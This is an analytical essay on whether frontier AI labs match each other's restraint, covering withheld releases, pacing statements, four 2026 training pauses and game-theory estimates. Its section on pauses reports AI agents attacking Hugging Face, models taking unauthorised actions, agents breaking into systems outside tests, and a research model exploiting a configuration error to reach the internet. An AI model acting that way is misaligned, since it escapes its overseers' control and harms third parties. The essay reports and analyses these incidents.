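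Anthropic finished a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude came out the following March. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, OpenAI knew roughly what Anthropic could release but didn't predict that Anthropic would hold it back. Anthropic's restraint could therefore hardly have reassured OpenAI, though OpenAI might have launched ChatGPT that winter even if it had known.

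In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer agreed. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded a new AI company within those six months. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so OpenAI may have done part of what the letter called for, but he gave no sign that the letter was the reason. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but it didn't name anyone to verify it. Anthropic's pause proposal of June 2026 would probably have relied on checks by peer labs, according to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

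### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations instead of the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. This time rivals learned about both the model and Anthropic's decision to limit its release.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month. It later restricted its cyber tools more tightly, as its models rose on its own risk scale. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety policy, and OpenAI reserved the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Its GPT-6.2 models, released in November, refuse some high-risk requests, and OpenAI plans to support approved defensive research through a separate programme, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2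 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*.

Amodei wrote that it was encouraging to see Anthropic's peers "come around to the same positions". But OpenAI's policy already called for stronger safeguards at that level, so the company might have imposed the same limits even if Mythos had never existed. The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) that the White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. A company that expects the government to inspect its model has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

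A developer also gives up less by limiting who may use a model than by delaying the next one, since it can still use the model for its own research. The announcement showed rivals how far behind they were. Google had reason to hurry because it had released no new flagship model since November 2025.

### The July statement

A total of 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

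Nobody held anything back by signing, and some signatories had doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take.

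John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can matter in a stag hunt, where two developers who both want to hold back will still race if each expects the other to. A public list of senior signatories makes them less likely to wrongly expect a race.

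But the signatories also wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A rival that believed this would have learned that its competitors would like a joint slowdown but that none would start one. That makes an agreement more likely, but gives the rival less reason to expect anyone to slow down without one.

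### Pauses that followed accidents

Within weeks, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training on their own. The table shows when a rival could have read about each of the four pauses of 2026.

| Pause | Length | When rivals could read about it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, part of its reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks | 18 August | Safety work after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
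| Anthropic, some training of unreleased models, August | Several weeks | 31 August | Unauthorised actions by its own models |
| OpenAI, training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | By 25 September; the end on 23 October | A model of its own reached the internet |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model, from November | At least six weeks | 30 November | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

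Anthropic's August pause was probably not a response to OpenAI's, although Anthropic announced it 13 days after OpenAI announced its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in late July. If "several" means three or more, the pause began by 10 August, before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic could have heard about OpenAI's plans privately, but the incidents were sufficient reason to pause.

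Anthropic did more than stop a training run. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features for a time. These measures would have delayed Anthropic's product work even if OpenAI had been paused throughout.

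The August pauses are a real example of two similar companies making similar choices without either influencing the other. Both were training agents with strong cyber skills and tested them with some safeguards removed, and at both, agents broke into systems outside the test. A forecaster at OpenAI who predicted that Anthropic would probably have the same trouble and react the same way would have been right. But as in the tickle defence, the accidents made the pauses predictable. Once OpenAI knew about Anthropic's incidents, its own decision to pause gave it little more evidence about what Anthropic would do.

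OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems and repaired the flaws they found. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

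The public did not learn that the pause had ended until 22 days later, twice as long as the pause itself. If a rival had promised to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did, and had relied on OpenAI's public statements, it would have paused in late September and waited about three weeks too long. A company that expected this would be reluctant to make such a promise, even if it trusted OpenAI completely. An evaluator with permission to announce the restart would have solved the problem.

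### Endorsements within nine hours

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of his rivals' replies. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

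Such quick agreement suggests they had mostly made up their minds already. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Four days before the essay, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Amodei's essay gave these people an occasion to say at the same time what some of them had already been saying separately.

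The developers were also all under the same pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, and members of Congress facing elections in November were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

The endorsements committed nobody to a delay. By Monday Altman was explaining that pacing didn't mean stopping, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. Shares in AI companies fell that day as investors considered the statements, apparently because they thought a slowdown had become somewhat more likely. David Sacks, a former Trump official and a critic of the request for an antitrust exemption, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone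 would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Hassabis's endorsement was much weaker evidence for predicting Google's next release than an interview with his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis had stopped running Google DeepMind in August, though he still chaired it. Kavukcuoglu gave his first interview in the job 11 days after Amodei's essay. He said that Google intended to release an early version of its next flagship model "as soon as possible" and would keep up its "fast-paced iterations", as quoted in BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*.

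### Matched monitoring

OpenAI matched one of Amodei's commitments. Altman promised on the same day to bring in embedded evaluators, and both companies had such programmes by November, though on different terms.

Amodei calls his explanation for why rivals copy such practices the Race to the Top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, and he doesn't name the practices. If the mechanism works, it should work best for practices that recruits can see and that don't slow the company much. It should therefore work better for bringing in outside evaluators than for a six-week delay, which would make staff who want to build the next model wait.

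The companies had also been talking privately. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic was already several weeks old by mid-September. In the same article, Chris Lehane of OpenAI compares the work to airlines cooperating on safety while competing for passengers. TheWrap cites a report in The Information that the three had discussed a body to set standards and coordinate model testing. Hassabis had publicly proposed a standards body in July, before any of the training pauses. These private talks could help each company predict the others, but they also make it harder for outsiders to know who influenced whom.

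Rivals didn't match OpenAI when it published its perplexity figures on 22 November. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanking the company and adding, "More than Anthropic did!" The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) later reported that no other developer had agreed to the proposed limits. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's head of AI said that companies' scores weren't directly comparable. Pachocki hadn't named a first limit or a date, so rivals had little to accept yet, though they could have published their own figures.

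### What the companies released that autumn

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was shelving it, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what users had authorised it to do. This gave Google and Anthropic a few weeks without competition from it.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later, with restricted access at first. Google had been trying to catch up for months, and The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* had described the launch as close five days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so the announcement should not be read as a response. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The next day, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is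 now available*). It released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 and introduced a third model, Hydrogen, that month, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in November, at most about two months after it could have released GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises a score 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2's on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the company's first public model with a "high" rating for speeding up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI added monitoring because of that rating, but the July signatories and Amodei had wanted to slow this acceleration of AI research.

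The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's progress in pretraining also sped up steeply during 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing. Its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and mostly affected later stages of training, so they could have had almost no effect on the underlying trend.

Until someone explains why a model wasn't released, outsiders can't tell whether the company withheld it for safety or abandoned it as uncompetitive, so a missing release is weak evidence of restraint. In an earlier case, Google's chief executive had promised a model called Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it never came out. Kavukcuoglu says that Google "took a little bit of a step back" and concentrated on faster, less powerful models.

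Google's releases are also compatible with a kind of pacing. If only the leader's progress creates danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, OpenAI and Anthropic could have tolerated Google's catching up, as long as Google stopped once it had caught up. Kavukcuoglu has not suggested that it would. When asked whether he worried about trailing, he said it was "a certainty that we are always gonna be at the frontier".

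### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company wanted to protect its models better against theft and make them behave more reliably, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models, limited the internal use of another, and promised to extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*).

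This was the only one of the four pauses that didn't follow an accident at the same company. It wasn't clearly a response to a rival's restraint, because OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier. Amodei presented it as a first step towards the law he was proposing, and it was also what Sacks had dared Anthropic to do.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but Anthropic doesn't lose all of that time, because smaller research projects are continuing and the company can use the computing power on models it already has. Rivals also have only Anthropic's word that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. A company whose secure data centres weren't ready could describe an unavoidable postponement as a voluntary one. METR's team inside Anthropic may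 be able to find out whether the delay was voluntary.

OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day but announced no delay. As of the first week of December, no rival seems to have postponed a training run in response. It was too soon to expect a postponement, and a rival might also be waiting to see whether Anthropic extends the delay in January.

### Whether the motives were commercial

Critics have offered commercial explanations for all this. Siegler lists three that cynics would give for the slowdown in August: the leading companies wanted to keep newcomers out, they needed to rein in spending before selling shares, or they had run out of computing power. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted by TheWrap, says that investors in Anthropic's planned share sale are being asked to pay for its credibility on safety, and that an essay like Amodei's reinforces that credibility. Noah Giansiracusa,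 a mathematician at Bentley University, had already doubted Anthropic's call in June, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

A shortage of computing power would explain a paused training run, but not why Anthropic moved product engineers from building new features to security work. The share sale explains Amodei's essay better than it explains OpenAI's conduct, because Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview the day before the essay appeared. He said there was too much safety work to do, though he may have had other reasons, such as OpenAI's finances. A wish to keep newcomers out would explain the companies' requests for regulation better than their pauses, which gave newcomers time to catch up.

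These motives can also coexist with sincere fear, and a rival can forecast what the company will do without fully separating them. If customers and investors reward Anthropic for caution, holding back when others don't hurts it less than the payoff tables assume, so its rivals should expect more restraint from it. That forecast would then depend on how long the reward lasts. A company that holds back mainly to impress buyers of its shares would have more reason to change course after the sale than one that fears its own models.

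### What so few cases can show

In the earlier calculations, u was the probability that one developer holds back if the other does. Suppose we count none of the four pauses in the table as having led a rival to delay. If u were 0.5, as the stag hunt requires, the chance of seeing no matching delay in four independent cases would be about 6%. If u were 0.25, it would be about 32%. On this count, developers probably match each other's delays less than half the time.

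But most of the pauses weren't fair tests. Anthropic's August pause became public only after several weeks of it had passed. OpenAI's September pause ended six days after the press reported it, and few boards could decide to stop a training run and do it that fast. OpenAI's August pause gave rivals a little longer, because the company kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic's current delay is the only one that gives rivals at least a month to respond, and it isn't over. With one fair test so far, there would be no match half the time even if u were 0.5.

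The cases aren't independent, since the same few companies appear in all of them. The result also changes if Anthropic's August pause is counted as a response to OpenAI's. The record leaves out restraint that nobody announced. Anthropic kept Claude back in 2022 without telling the public, and there may be other withheld models that never became known.

The record is also consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A rival would keep working through an 11-day pause in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is always its better option, and also in a stag hunt if it expected the pause to end before its own delay could matter. To learn which game its rivals were playing, a developer would have to announce a long pause in advance, let evaluators confirm when it started and stopped, and say what it wanted the others to do. Anthropic's delay met the first condition only partly, because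 Amodei announced it after it had begun. He also didn't say that Anthropic would extend it if a rival delayed too.
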